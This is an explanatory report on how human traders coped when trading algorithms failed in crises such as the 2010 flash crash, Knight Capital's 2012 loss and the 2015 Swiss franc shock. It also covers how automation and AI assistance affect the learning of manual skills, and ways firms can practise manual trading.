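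Dealers value an ETF by adding up the prices of what it holds. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 500 stocks, 100 of them have not opened, and a dealer thinks each of those could open as much as 10 per cent lower than expected. If they all did, the fund would be worth 2 per cent less than the dealer's estimate. A careful dealer would quote a much wider spread or stop quoting. In a research note that December, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them in ETFs and similar products.

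The late openings cannot explain all of this, because many investors were also trying to sell at once and dealers had trouble hedging. The delay may also have produced better prices in the late shares. But even a market maker with good judgement needs time to apply it to one share after another, and meanwhile everyone who trades something related to those shares has to wait or guess. The ETF pauses also show that pausing trading is not always enough. Some funds stopped, reopened and stopped again because nobody had found out in the meantime what they were worth.

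### What happened when the floor closed

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor because of COVID-19 and moved to fully electronic trading. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor contributed. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in shares that lost the floor with the change over the same days in control shares that did not. A simple before-and-after comparison of the NYSE would have been misleading because markets were changing so fast that month.

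Suppose, for illustration, that the spread on floor-traded shares rises from 10 cents to 13, while the spread on the control shares rises from 8 cents to 10. Floor-traded shares now cost 3 cents more to trade, but the control shares also cost 2 cents more, so the estimated effect of the closure is the remaining 1 cent.

By this measure, closing the floor widened spreads and increased pricing errors, which are temporary departures of a share's price from its estimated true value. *Not so fast, robots*, a news release from the School of Management at Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo, reports that pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent. A typical error of 10 cents would therefore become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. An individual investor would hardly notice the difference, but it could add up to a considerable sum over a day's trading.

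The method assumes that both groups of shares would have changed equally if the floor had stayed open. But on the morning it closed, the Federal Reserve announced very large new support for the US economy, which may have affected some kinds of company more than others. The researchers could partly address this problem because the floor reopened in two stages, with a few brokers returning in late May and some designated market makers in mid-June.

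Brogaard and colleagues infer from the two reopenings that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can improve the result by giving a broker some freedom to decide how and when to trade. Both ideas fit what Beunza and Millo saw in 2003, when Ryan told a broker to come back later and the broker was free to do so.

Traders did not lose their skills over the weekend when the floor closed. Designated market makers kept running their algorithms from elsewhere with the same experience as before, but they no longer had the crowd around them or their manual auctions. The worse results therefore show the value of being on the floor with colleagues and the right tools, rather than the effect of skill decay.

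Phil Mackintosh, chief economist at the rival exchange Nasdaq, reached the opposite conclusion about the floor from the same month's trading. *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020) compared large companies in the S&P 500 index on the two exchanges. Nasdaq shares opened closer to their average price over the next five minutes, and their prices moved less in the five minutes before the close. Their spreads were also narrower all day, and the difference grew as markets became more stressed, when human judgement should have been most useful. The NYSE did worse at the open even though it sometimes delayed auctions by more than 15 minutes, which gave its market makers time to see how other shares were trading.

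These figures compare two whole exchanges, with different companies and different rules, so they don't isolate the floor. The changes after 23 March are more informative, and they are mixed:

| Nasdaq shares against NYSE shares | Floor open | Floor closed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread around the open | 48% lower | 38% lower |
| Spread before the close | 13% lower | 25% lower |

After the floor shut, NYSE spreads before the market close went from about 15 per cent wider than Nasdaq's to about 33 per cent wider. The NYSE also offered the best available price in NYSE-listed shares only 28 per cent of the time, down from 36 per cent. This agrees with Brogaard and colleagues, and Mackintosh suggests that the NYSE's system might put investors at a significant disadvantage without an open floor. Around the open, however, the NYSE's disadvantage shrank when its floor traders left. Manual openings may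 have been doing little good, but Mackintosh had only about a week of data from after the closure, and the market may just have been calmer by then.

Both exchanges had money at stake in this argument because they compete to list companies. The NYSE promotes its market makers as a protection against volatility, while Nasdaq has an incentive to call them expensive and outdated. Mackintosh's figures are useful because he described his methods openly, but he chose the measures and the dates. The academic study is a better guide to what the floor added in 2020, and it found a modest benefit.

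## How did traders without an exchange floor cope when algorithms failed or withdrew?

Most firms that traded shares on 6 May 2010 had no auction to run and no floor brokers to consult. When their programs paused, staff had only screens, keyboards and telephones, and had minutes to decide whether to continue trading by hand. Currency traders faced the same decision in 2015 and 2016. In most of these cases, people were short of time, colleagues or willingness to take risk, so it is unclear whether they had also lost skill.

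### Too many shares on 6 May 2010

Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far. According to the CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), people then had to judge whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost, and whether its systems could cope. Some firms widened their spreads, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to trading by hand, but only in some of their securities, because they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

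If a trader takes ten seconds per stock, as in the earlier example, one trader replacing a program that quotes 500 stocks would take about 83 minutes to go through the list once. Ten traders would take a little over eight minutes, and on 6 May a price could collapse and recover in that time. The firm would need 84 traders to renew every price once a minute.

Even a trader who needed only five seconds per stock would take 42 minutes to price about 500 stocks once. At ten seconds per stock, a trader could use 15 minutes either to price 90 stocks once or to reprice six stocks every minute. A sensible trader would probably choose stocks in which the firm had large positions or had to give clients a price, and leave the rest without a quote.

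Firms also had a good reason to stay out even where they could have kept up, because they feared that exchanges would cancel some of their trades and not others. Suppose a trader buys 10,000 shares at $15, when they had been trading at $40, and sells them a few minutes later at $38, for a profit of $230,000. If the exchange cancels the purchase as an obvious error but lets the sale stand, the firm has sold 10,000 shares that it doesn't own. When the price returns to $40, it loses $20,000 buying them back, even though the trader was right that $15 was too low.

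Some firms normally filled individual investors' orders from their own holdings, but that afternoon they passed most of those orders on to the exchanges. Doing so took no manual skill and protected the firms, but it sent more sell orders to markets that were short of buyers.

One of the largest sellers, a mutual fund company, had a different problem, its choice of algorithm. It wanted to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As frightened traders pushed up the volume, the algorithm sold faster, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

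Choosing an algorithm is a supervisor's skill, but experience of trading by hand might have helped. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. A trader who had sold futures by hand in a falling market might have known that volume also rises when many traders are trying to get out.

### Knight Capital's two problems

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in US shares, had to stop a faulty program and then close the positions it had built up. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, technicians had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders, but missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept sending orders without counting the ones already filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders.

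Staff spent that time looking for the cause while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old code there too. Like the pilots with false airspeed readings, they knew something was wrong well before they knew how to respond. To stop the losses, they needed to cut off all eight servers and look for the fault afterwards.

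Once the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own in another 74, and would have to buy those back. If the whole market moved, gains on one side would nearly offset losses on the other. A 1 per cent fall, for example, would have cost $35 million on the shares it owned and gained $31.5 million on those it had sold. The greater danger was in the individual shares. Knight's own buying had pushed some prices up, so those shares could fetch less than the latest price on the screen.

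By the next day Knight had got rid of the whole position, which the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought, according to press reports. Selling to one buyer replaces 154 sets of decisions about size and timing with a single negotiation over price, but the seller still has to know what a fair price is. On positions worth $6.65 billion in total, two percentage points of discount come to $133 million. A trader who can estimate the cost of selling the shares in the market knows which offers are too low. But a firm that may not survive the week can't easily refuse them, so Knight's shortage of capital probably mattered more than its traders' skill.

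Knight announced a loss of about $440 million, which the SEC later put at more than $460 million. An executive at a similar firm told Markets Media that Knight's processes and systems had failed, and that his own firm had responded by repeatedly checking its controls. Such checks make a fault less likely, but they don't prepare anyone to dispose of 154 unwanted positions.

### People at keyboards in the Swiss franc shock

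From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by offering to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. At 9:30 London time on 15 January 2015, it announced without warning that it would stop. The exchange rate hardly moved for 44 seconds. Then the euro fell below 1.20 francs, and in about 20 minutes the franc gained roughly 41 per cent.

*Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined what people and programs did on EBS, the main electronic platform for trading francs between banks. EBS records whether an order came from a keyboard or from a computer connected directly to the platform. It also separates banks' programs, which mostly carry out clients' orders and hedge risks, from those of hedge funds and other non-banks. Programs accounted for about 70 per cent of the platform's trading.

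A trader provides liquidity by posting an order that waits for someone to accept it, and takes liquidity by trading against an order already posted. The table gives each group's share of euro-franc trading in the first 23 minutes after the announcement. The last row follows by subtraction.

| Who traded | Liquidity provided | Liquidity taken | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at keyboards | 51% | 21% | +30 |
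| Banks' programs | 40% | 55% | −15 |
| Non-banks' programs | 9% | 24% | −15 |

People provided far more liquidity than they took, while banks' and non-banks' programs both took more than they provided. Breedon and colleagues call the banks' programs the largest net takers, but their more exact figures don't support this. The differences between liquidity provided and liquidity taken must add up to zero across the three groups. The difference was +30.5 for people and −14.6 for banks' programs, so it was −15.9 for non-banks' programs, which makes them slightly larger net takers than the banks' programs.

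Human traders also offered better prices than programs over the day as a whole. The researchers measured the effective spread, which is the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and best offer, as a percentage of that midpoint. If the midpoint is 1.0000 francs and somebody sells a million euros at 0.9950, the effective spread is 0.5 per cent and costs the seller 5,000 francs. The median spread on 15 January widened for trades where a person provided the liquidity, but it widened much more where a program did. The comparison is imperfect because people may have traded more in calmer moments, and a midpoint means little when the order book is almost empty.

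By the researchers' measure, banks' programs accounted for 92 per cent of the euro's movement against the franc in the first 23 minutes. The researchers squared each price change and credited it to whoever had started the trade, so large moves count much more than small ones. If one trade moves the price by 3 per cent and another by 1 per cent, the first accounts for nine-tenths of the total.

Part of the difference between people and programs reflects the jobs the banks had given them, so it doesn't necessarily mean the programs traded badly. The ten largest dealer banks held currency options that could have required about €4.5 billion of hedging trades for every 1 per cent move in the euro against the franc. Banks usually do this hedging by program, but a person hedging the same options by hand would also have had to take liquidity.

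Breedon and colleagues also estimated whose trading helped the exchange rate reach its new level. Before the shock, non-banks' programs contributed much more information to the price than either people or banks' programs did. On the day of the shock, people contributed the most of the three groups. This result is less certain than the findings on each group's share of trading, because the researchers divided the day into five-minute periods, which gives at most 108 observations, and their equation for price changes alone has 23 coefficients.

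### Who were the people at the keyboards?

The SNB was probably one of them. Fifteen seconds before the announcement, a block of bids for more than €450 million vanished from the order book, and soon after 9:53 a block of about €4 billion appeared. The researchers presume that the central bank placed both. They believe it stayed out of the market in between, so the first 23 minutes best show what other people did. For the day as a whole, they removed trades that looked like the SNB's, based on the size of the standing bids, keyboard entry and prices ending in 00 or 50. Even without those trades, programs provided less liquidity, net of what they took, than before the shock.

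The SNB could also have influenced people without trading with them, because a trader who expects a central bank to return to the market has a reason to buy euros as they fall. *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, is more cautious about the programs, saying that they appear to have contributed to the market's deterioration. It also concludes that the SNB helped more by signalling than by trading.

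The EBS data don't show whether any of these people normally supervised algorithms. Nearly a third of trading on the platform was manual in ordinary times, so many of those who helped may have been trading by hand the day before. Their record supports the idea that practising traders are useful in a crisis, but it's weaker evidence that someone who has spent five years watching a pricing program could do the same.

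There is some evidence that traders returned to older methods. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by central bank staff, also describes an earlier shock in which automated dealers stopped quoting francs and several banks found that their electronic prices couldn't keep up with the market. Users initially went back to methods such as trading by voice, then resumed electronic trading once they had adjusted their systems.

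This fallback was possible partly because a person can follow one exchange rate closely and telephone a few banks about it, but can't do the same for 500 stocks. The shock also had a cause that everyone could understand. Currency dealers in January 2015 knew the cap was gone and had to estimate what the franc was worth without it, whereas share dealers in May 2010 first had to find out whether any news explained the price moves.

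Some traders still made elementary mistakes. Within ten seconds, shortly after 9:32, five trades of a million euros each went through at 0.0015 francs per euro, or 1,500 francs per trade. EBS confirmed that traders had made errors, and the parties settled the trades privately. The errors may have been typing mistakes or wrong settings in a program. Either way, a trader under pressure can judge the market sensibly and still enter a badly wrong price.

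Providing liquidity was also not always profitable. A trader who bought a million euros at 1.10 francs and sold them at 1.04 would have lost 60,000 francs, while one who waited to buy at 0.95 and sold at the same price would have gained 90,000. The study shows that people bought euros as the price fell, but not how much money they made or lost.

People may have helped mainly because they behaved differently from the programs. *Algos all go?*, a short Bank of England blog article by Breedon, Chen and colleagues, suggests that the algorithms responded in similar ways, which undermined the usual benefit of having many kinds of trader in a market. If so, even a slow, slightly out-of-practice trader could be useful, provided they were willing to buy when the programs were selling.

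### Sterling after midnight

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by almost 9 per cent against the dollar. On Thomson Reuters' trading platform, it fell from 1.2600 to 1.1491 in 38 seconds. A supervisor as quick as the ATD trader, who took 52 seconds to stop his faulty program, would have acted only after the pound had reached its lowest price.

People could do more in the next ten minutes or so, when few firms were quoting and large trades got very poor prices. By about 00:20 the pound had settled 2.2 per cent below its starting level. Market participants told BIS that some programs had widened their spreads and carried on, while others had stopped for between two and 30 minutes. Some of those that stopped restarted by themselves, but many needed a manager to override the controls.

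Clients who lost electronic quotes could not always get a price by telephone, because some firms stopped dealing by voice before they stopped dealing electronically. Others stopped electronic dealing first. When firms resumed dealing, some restarted their algorithms first, often with a person's approval, and others began with voice trading.

### What the night staff lacked

It was early morning in Asia, outside the pound's main trading hours. Market participants said that some institutions had staff on duty who were less experienced in trading sterling. BIS thinks these staff probably had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk, and may have known less about which algorithms suited the conditions.

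The lower limits would have held back even an excellent trader. Using supervisory data from 12 banks, BIS estimated that option hedges and clients' orders might have required the banks to sell up to about £3.5 billion as sterling fell, although they probably didn't sell all of it. If each night trader could hold £20 million, buying that much would have taken 175 of them. Practice at entering orders doesn't change such a limit, but a firm can raise it in advance or let a senior person do so by telephone.

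The gap in expertise concerned algorithms rather than trading by hand. Suppose a client wants to sell £20 million over ten minutes. One execution algorithm sells £2 million every minute at any available price, and another does the same but stops if the pound falls below $1.24. If the first algorithm sells one batch at $1.15 that the client could have sold at $1.23 15 minutes later, the client loses $160,000. The trader who picked that algorithm may be able to sell pounds by hand, but needed to know how it would behave when the bids disappeared, just as the mutual fund company needed to in 2010.

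BIS did not measure how much the inexperienced staff mattered. It relied on what market participants told it and did not compare firms with more and less experienced staff. Its statistical analysis gives a rough idea of the other factors involved. In the four days before the crash, when the pound's range within a minute grew by 10 pips (a pip is a hundredth of a cent), the spread widened by about 2.0 pips at night but only about 0.3 pips by day.

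The night-time figures roughly match what happened to spreads in the first minute of the crash, but after that spreads were wider than the model predicted. Ordinary night-time conditions may therefore account for the first minute, while staffing could have contributed to the slow recovery. But the estimates come from only a few days and are imprecise. They also don't fully separate the effects of time of day and staffing, because inexperienced traders with low limits may be one reason the market is thin every night.

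The Chicago futures exchange, CME, also contributed. It paused trading in sterling futures three times, for ten seconds, two minutes and ten seconds, and between the pauses it didn't allow the price to fall below a fixed limit. Some automated dealers used the futures price to check their own, so the pauses may have made it harder for them to quote. An experienced trader could still have compared prices on other platforms, but with less confidence than usual.

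### A loss of discretion

BIS came closest to describing a loss of trading skill when it discussed stop-loss orders. A client who places one tells a dealer to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A dealer can use discretion, for example by selling a little at a time or waiting for bids to return. Some dealers told BIS that firms now carried out these orders with less regard for their effect on the market. Either the dealers had become less confident in their ability to use discretion, or they thought the rules on getting retail clients the best result didn't allow it.

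The dealers may have lost confidence because they rarely handled such orders by hand, which would fit Bainbridge's account of supervisors who lose judgement through disuse. The rules could explain their behaviour equally well, because a dealer who sells at once has followed the instruction, but one who waits for a better price and gets a worse one may have to justify the decision to the client and a regulator. BIS didn't test which reason mattered more or how well the dealers would have used discretion.

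### Able to trade, but unwilling

A trader who bought £1 million that night at $1.15 and sold it when the market had settled at about $1.232 would have made $82,000. Yet many institutions told BIS that they were content to have withdrawn. They were free to leave because participants in the currency market have no formal duty to quote prices.

Traders had reasons not to buy besides fear of a further fall. Firms later cancelled or repriced some of the trades, so buyers could not be sure of keeping the pounds they bought cheaply. In the UK, some traders also worried that dealing far from the earlier price could break the rules on market conduct. A trader with excellent market feel might therefore have recognised that 1.15 was far too low and still decided not to buy.

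Sometimes even a dealer who is willing to trade has no reliable way to reduce the risk of doing so. On 24 August 2015, when many NYSE shares opened late, the New Zealand dollar fell by about 10 per cent against the yen in two minutes and recovered within 35 minutes. According to the BIS, dealers had stopped quoting because the usual relationships between markets were changing and they couldn't hedge one position with another in real time. Practice in normal markets would have taught them relationships that no longer held.

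The crash of October 1987 suggests that practised manual traders withdraw too. Many dealers in off-exchange shares then worked by telephone. According to WatersTechnology's *Auto-Ex Systems Hold Up Under Heavy Volume*, they may have let their telephones ring that week while computers kept filling orders. These dealers traded by hand every day, so skill decay can't explain any failure to answer. Most delays occurred at handoffs between people and machines, as when a specialist on the NYSE floor waited for orders from a printer. A firm that switches from programs to people mid-crisis creates many such handoffs at once.

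### The tariff turmoil and the CME outage of 2025

In April 2025, share prices fell sharply after the US government announced much higher tariffs on imports. On 7 April, US shares rose by several per cent within minutes on a false report that the president was considering a 90-day pause, then fell back when the White House denied it. Supervisors had to decide whether to trust the report, and whether to widen their programs' spreads or switch the programs off. The Federal Reserve judged that trading remained orderly that month although liquidity was poor, so the episode probably tested people's ability to supervise algorithms more than their ability to trade without them.

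The CME outage of 28 November 2025 was a clearer case of failure. A cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago stopped futures trading for more than ten hours. It also interrupted EBS, the platform in the franc study, which CME had bought in 2018. Dealers were without the futures price for most of a working day in Europe and Asia, compared with a few minutes in the sterling crash. Reuters reported that some European brokers could not offer certain products.

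Accounts of these two events mainly cover prices, volumes and the technical fault, so they give little idea of how much business moved to the telephone. During the outage, a skilled trader could have estimated a price from shares, bonds or another exchange's futures and quoted it to a client by voice. But the trader could not have hedged any resulting deal with CME futures until the exchange reopened. Trading on the exchange's floor was not an alternative, because CME had closed nearly all its futures pits in 2015.

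## Do newer traders learn the manual skill at all?

In 2015, CME closed nearly all its futures pits, one of the places where people learned to trade by hand. Someone who joined a futures firm the following year may supervise algorithms very well without ever having worked a large order themselves. If that person trades badly when the program stops, skill decay isn't the cause, because they never had the skill. The Air France co-pilots were in much the same position when they had to fly by hand at high altitude.

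In a crisis, a veteran trader who is out of practice may make the same mistakes as a new one who never learned to trade by hand, but the veteran needs much less time to improve. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a short period of practice might restore much of the veteran's ability, while the new trader would be learning the skill for the first time. The studies of pilots are also more reassuring about veterans than about new traders, because the pilots who kept their hand-eye skills had learned them thoroughly.

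Veterans who made markets by hand must be getting scarce on US share desks. Someone who started at 22 and spent just one year doing it before shares began to be priced in cents in 2001 would be about 48 today. Bond and options desks have more time before their veterans become scarce, because people there still price some trades themselves.

### From small orders to large ones

Trainees on a manual desk typically learned in stages. At first they sat beside a senior trader, wrote up trades, answered the telephone and listened. Later they handled small client orders that the senior trader had no time for. Once they could do that reliably, the firm let them hold small positions of their own, and they found out each day whether they had judged a price correctly.

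Firms tend to give pricing programs the small, routine trades first, because these are the easiest to automate. The trades left for people are too large or too unusual for the program, and no sensible firm gives those to a beginner. Suppose a trainee buys 500 shares at $50.00, underestimates how much selling is still to come, and sells at $49.80. The trainee loses $100. If a program handles every trade below 100,000 shares, the smallest trade left for a person is 200 times as large, and the same mistake leads to a $20,000 loss. The firm could reserve some small trades for trainees, but it would have to accept worse results on them than the program would get.

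Trainees can still learn by listening where traders talk. A recruit at TradeCo could have learned a good deal about options from the argument over Tesla, but a trainee has less to overhear on a desk where a program sets the prices. Software developers describe a similar change. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, reports that in 12 of 13 accounts they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something because AI answered those questions. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) also said they talked problems through with peers less when they worked with AI.

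The NYSE floor kept part of the old apprenticeship because people still ran auctions there every day. But even Beunza and Millo doubted that such limited practice could train the next generation.

### Trainees who mostly watch

Surgery offers good evidence of what happens to trainees when an expert no longer needs their help. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) compares robotic operations with traditional open ones. He writes in *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (SurgRob, 2022) that he watched 94 operations at five hospitals, totaling 478 hours, and then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more hospitals.

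In open surgery, residents (doctors training as surgeons) learned well by taking a gradually larger part in the operation. A surgeon using a robot didn't need the resident's hands. Beane wrote in Medical Xpress (2018) that surgeons therefore let residents operate much less, and often took back control when they did. He told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice". The few who became competent did so partly by going around the approved training, for example by specialising in robotic work early and operating with less supervision than the rules required.

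The surgeons had a good reason to keep the controls. An article on Robohub describes an expert who removed lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident who struggled to do the same in forty. Trading firms face the same temptation whenever a program can fill an order better than a trainee. But a trainee's bad trade costs only money, and the firm can limit how much, so it can let beginners struggle in a way that a hospital can't. Beane relied on senior surgeons to judge which trainees were good, so his work shows the loss of practice more directly than the loss of skill.

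Investment banking is closer to trading. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) is a two-year observational study of four groups in one investment bank that used software for financial analysis. It examines "black boxing", or trusting a tool without understanding how it works. The groups had two distinct ways of checking whether an analysis was sound, so the habits of checking a recruit learned could depend on which group they joined. The bankers were not traders, though, and watching people use their software can't show how they would manage without it.

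### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm, called AccComp in the paper, that lost its software. The researchers happened to be interviewing the staff soon afterwards. AccComp's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and of how much of each asset's cost the client had written off.

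The amount a company writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it claims for tax. Suppose a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost each year in its accounts and claims €15,000 on its tax return. Somebody has to record the €5,000 difference, and if nobody does for two years, the records are €10,000 out. AccComp's program recorded the difference automatically and filled in the tax forms. The firm used it for seven years, or for more than ten according to an earlier paper on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018).

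The loss stayed hidden because the program worked very well. The tax office rarely found errors in the reports, and when officials asked a question, the program had often already produced the answer. One accountant copied it into her reply. The accountants could see explanations of the program's calculations but seldom looked. AccComp sent one person to outside training and expected that person to teach the others, but never tested the others.

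In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The accountants asked to keep some features, but they couldn't list everything the old program had done. The one person with up-to-date training soon left. Months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why figures didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounts and the tax returns because, an accountant called Amy said, "we kind of didn't even know" that the old program did this.

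Amy had not done this work by hand before the program arrived. Her colleague Sue had, and had lost the skill. The 2018 paper explicitly distinguishes never learning a skill from losing it, but Sue's experience didn't prevent the omission either, so the case is weaker evidence in favor of veterans than one might expect. A trader could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a share closes at $50.00 and from the next morning new buyers no longer receive a $1 dividend. The pricing program lowers its quotes to about $49.00. If the program fails and other firms have stopped quoting, a trader who doesn't know about the adjustment might bid from yesterday's price and overpay by $10,000 on 10,000 shares.

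Recovery was slow. Consultants from the old program's supplier traced the missing entries and corrected the reports. The accountants studied the law and the program's manual, and used the program's old results to work out how it had calculated them. They solved practice cases together and wrote instructions for one another, and managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

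A trading desk would rarely have two years, or old cases that staff could take their time working out. The study covers only one firm, and only three of the people interviewed for the earlier paper had used both systems. The researchers relied on what staff remembered instead of testing them, and they didn't measure whether Sue recovered faster than Amy, the comparison that would matter most here.

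### What people learn with a program's help

One way to test whether help prevents learning is to randomly assign people to work with or without it. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

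The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17 per cent. The effect size was 0.74, so a typical person in the AI group did worse than about 77 per cent of those who had worked without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had met more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them themselves.

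How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
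| Had the AI find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, whereas traders learn the job over years.

Larger experiments found smaller effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without AI, then removed the AI without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, against 74 per cent for those who had not. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, where weak participants could stay in by copying answers.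 A second experiment with 585 people screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. People who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76, about the same as people who had no AI.

Help from AI may also leave people with a poorer memory of their own work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, 12 of the 29 who had used AI couldn't recall any of the code they had submitted two days earlier, compared with one of the other 26. A supervisor who has to take over a position needs this kind of memory of what the firm bought and why.

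In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a small web game, either with an AI agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only general examples. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less well. A trading firm that judges recruits by their results while the algorithm is running could likewise fail to notice which of them understand the market.

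Learning could be harder for traders who supervise an algorithm than for the programmers who used these assistants. The programmers still had a task to complete and could ask the AI to explain itself, whereas a supervisor may have no trade to complete and nobody to ask for an explanation. Still, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments measure learning only in small groups and data on everyday use don't measure it at all.

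### What recruits may know better

Recruits may not need to learn to trade by hand if handling a modern crisis mostly requires knowledge of algorithms, data and code. Several of the failures described earlier fit that view. Knight's staff and the mutual fund company in 2010 both needed to understand the programs they were using better. A recruit who has worked with such programs from the first day may understand them better than someone who made markets by telephone, and has no habits from an older market to unlearn.

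Research on other workplaces gives this argument some support. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) cite a finding that workers who know less about a task can make up for it by knowing more about the system that performs it. At AccComp, this stopped working once the system was no longer available, and a trader whose program has failed is in the same position.

Firms also cannot assume that recruits will be good with code. Many now learn to program with AI, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the people who did so were weakest at finding faults, which supervisors have to do when an algorithm goes wrong. Balepur and colleagues found that students who knew more about web programming understood their code better even when an AI agent had written it, so ordinary programming training still seems worthwhile.

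After Knight's program stopped, a recruit who is good with data could have written a short program to check all 154 holdings against the exchanges' records, probably much faster than a veteran could have checked them by hand. A veteran would have been better suited to negotiating a price for the whole position. A desk that employs both can divide the work between them, but only until its veterans retire.

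## Should firms practise manual trading or make it unnecessary?

A firm can have its supervisors practise trading by hand, or reduce the need for them to do it. The case for each depends on what the desk trades, how often people have to take over, and how much better a practised trader would do than an unpractised one.

### Four ways to practise

The most direct method is to have traders regularly handle some real orders by hand. A bank's bond desk could switch off automatic pricing for its smaller clients one morning a month, and a fund's desk could give every fiftieth order to a person. The traders then deal with counterparties who react to what they do. The daily auctions on the New York Stock Exchange floor provide this kind of practice. But mistakes cost real money, and a sensible firm will schedule the practice for calm days, so traders learn little about selling when bids have disappeared.

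A simulator can replay a crisis without that expense. The trader starts with an unwanted position and sees the order book as it was on, say, 6 May 2010. The firm has to rename the shares and rescale the prices, or traders will recognise the day and remember that prices recovered. The simulator also has to adjust the recorded prices in response to the trader's orders. In a simple version, every 1,000 shares sold lowers all later bids by a cent, and half of that effect wears off within ten minutes. Nobody knows the right figures for a crisis, so the firm should vary them.

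Some firms already have recordings of market stress that traders could practise on. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some firms replay such periods to test their algorithms, and quickly add new crises as they happen. It does not mention any firm having its traders practise on the same replays.

In an unannounced drill, a manager cuts off the program and the trader has to carry out all four takeover tasks. This tests things that a planned session leaves out, such as noticing the failure, catching up with the morning's trades and finding the password for the emergency screen. The firm can run the drill on a copy of its trading system that receives live prices but can't send orders.

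The method that takes the least time is active supervision, in which the trader predicts what the algorithm will do next. For ten trades a day, the screen could hide the program's price until the trader has typed in their own. At 30 seconds a trade, this would take five minutes a day. For example, the trader might offer 99.40 for a client's bonds when the program pays 99.46. If other dealers soon trade at 99.41, the trader's price was closer to the market. Comparing both prices with later trades is important because a trader who only tries to match the program will also learn its mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a trading desk. The best evidence for it is the results on mind-wandering in pilots, which are only suggestive.

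### What aviation's training rules have achieved

Compliance with a rule requiring a minimum amount of recent activity is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee skill. Airline pilots in the United States and Europe must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers. They can meet this requirement with very little hand-flying, by switching the autopilot on soon after take-off and off shortly before landing. A typical long-haul captain in Haslbeck and colleagues' study met it easily, yet about a quarter of the captains strayed outside the licensing limits.

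In January 2013 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because flight data showed an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing pilots' manual skills, so the regulator had little way of knowing whether its advice had worked.

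Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall. Nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study handled a similar problem badly. But fatal accidents of this kind were already so rare that a fall in their number would be weak evidence that the training works.

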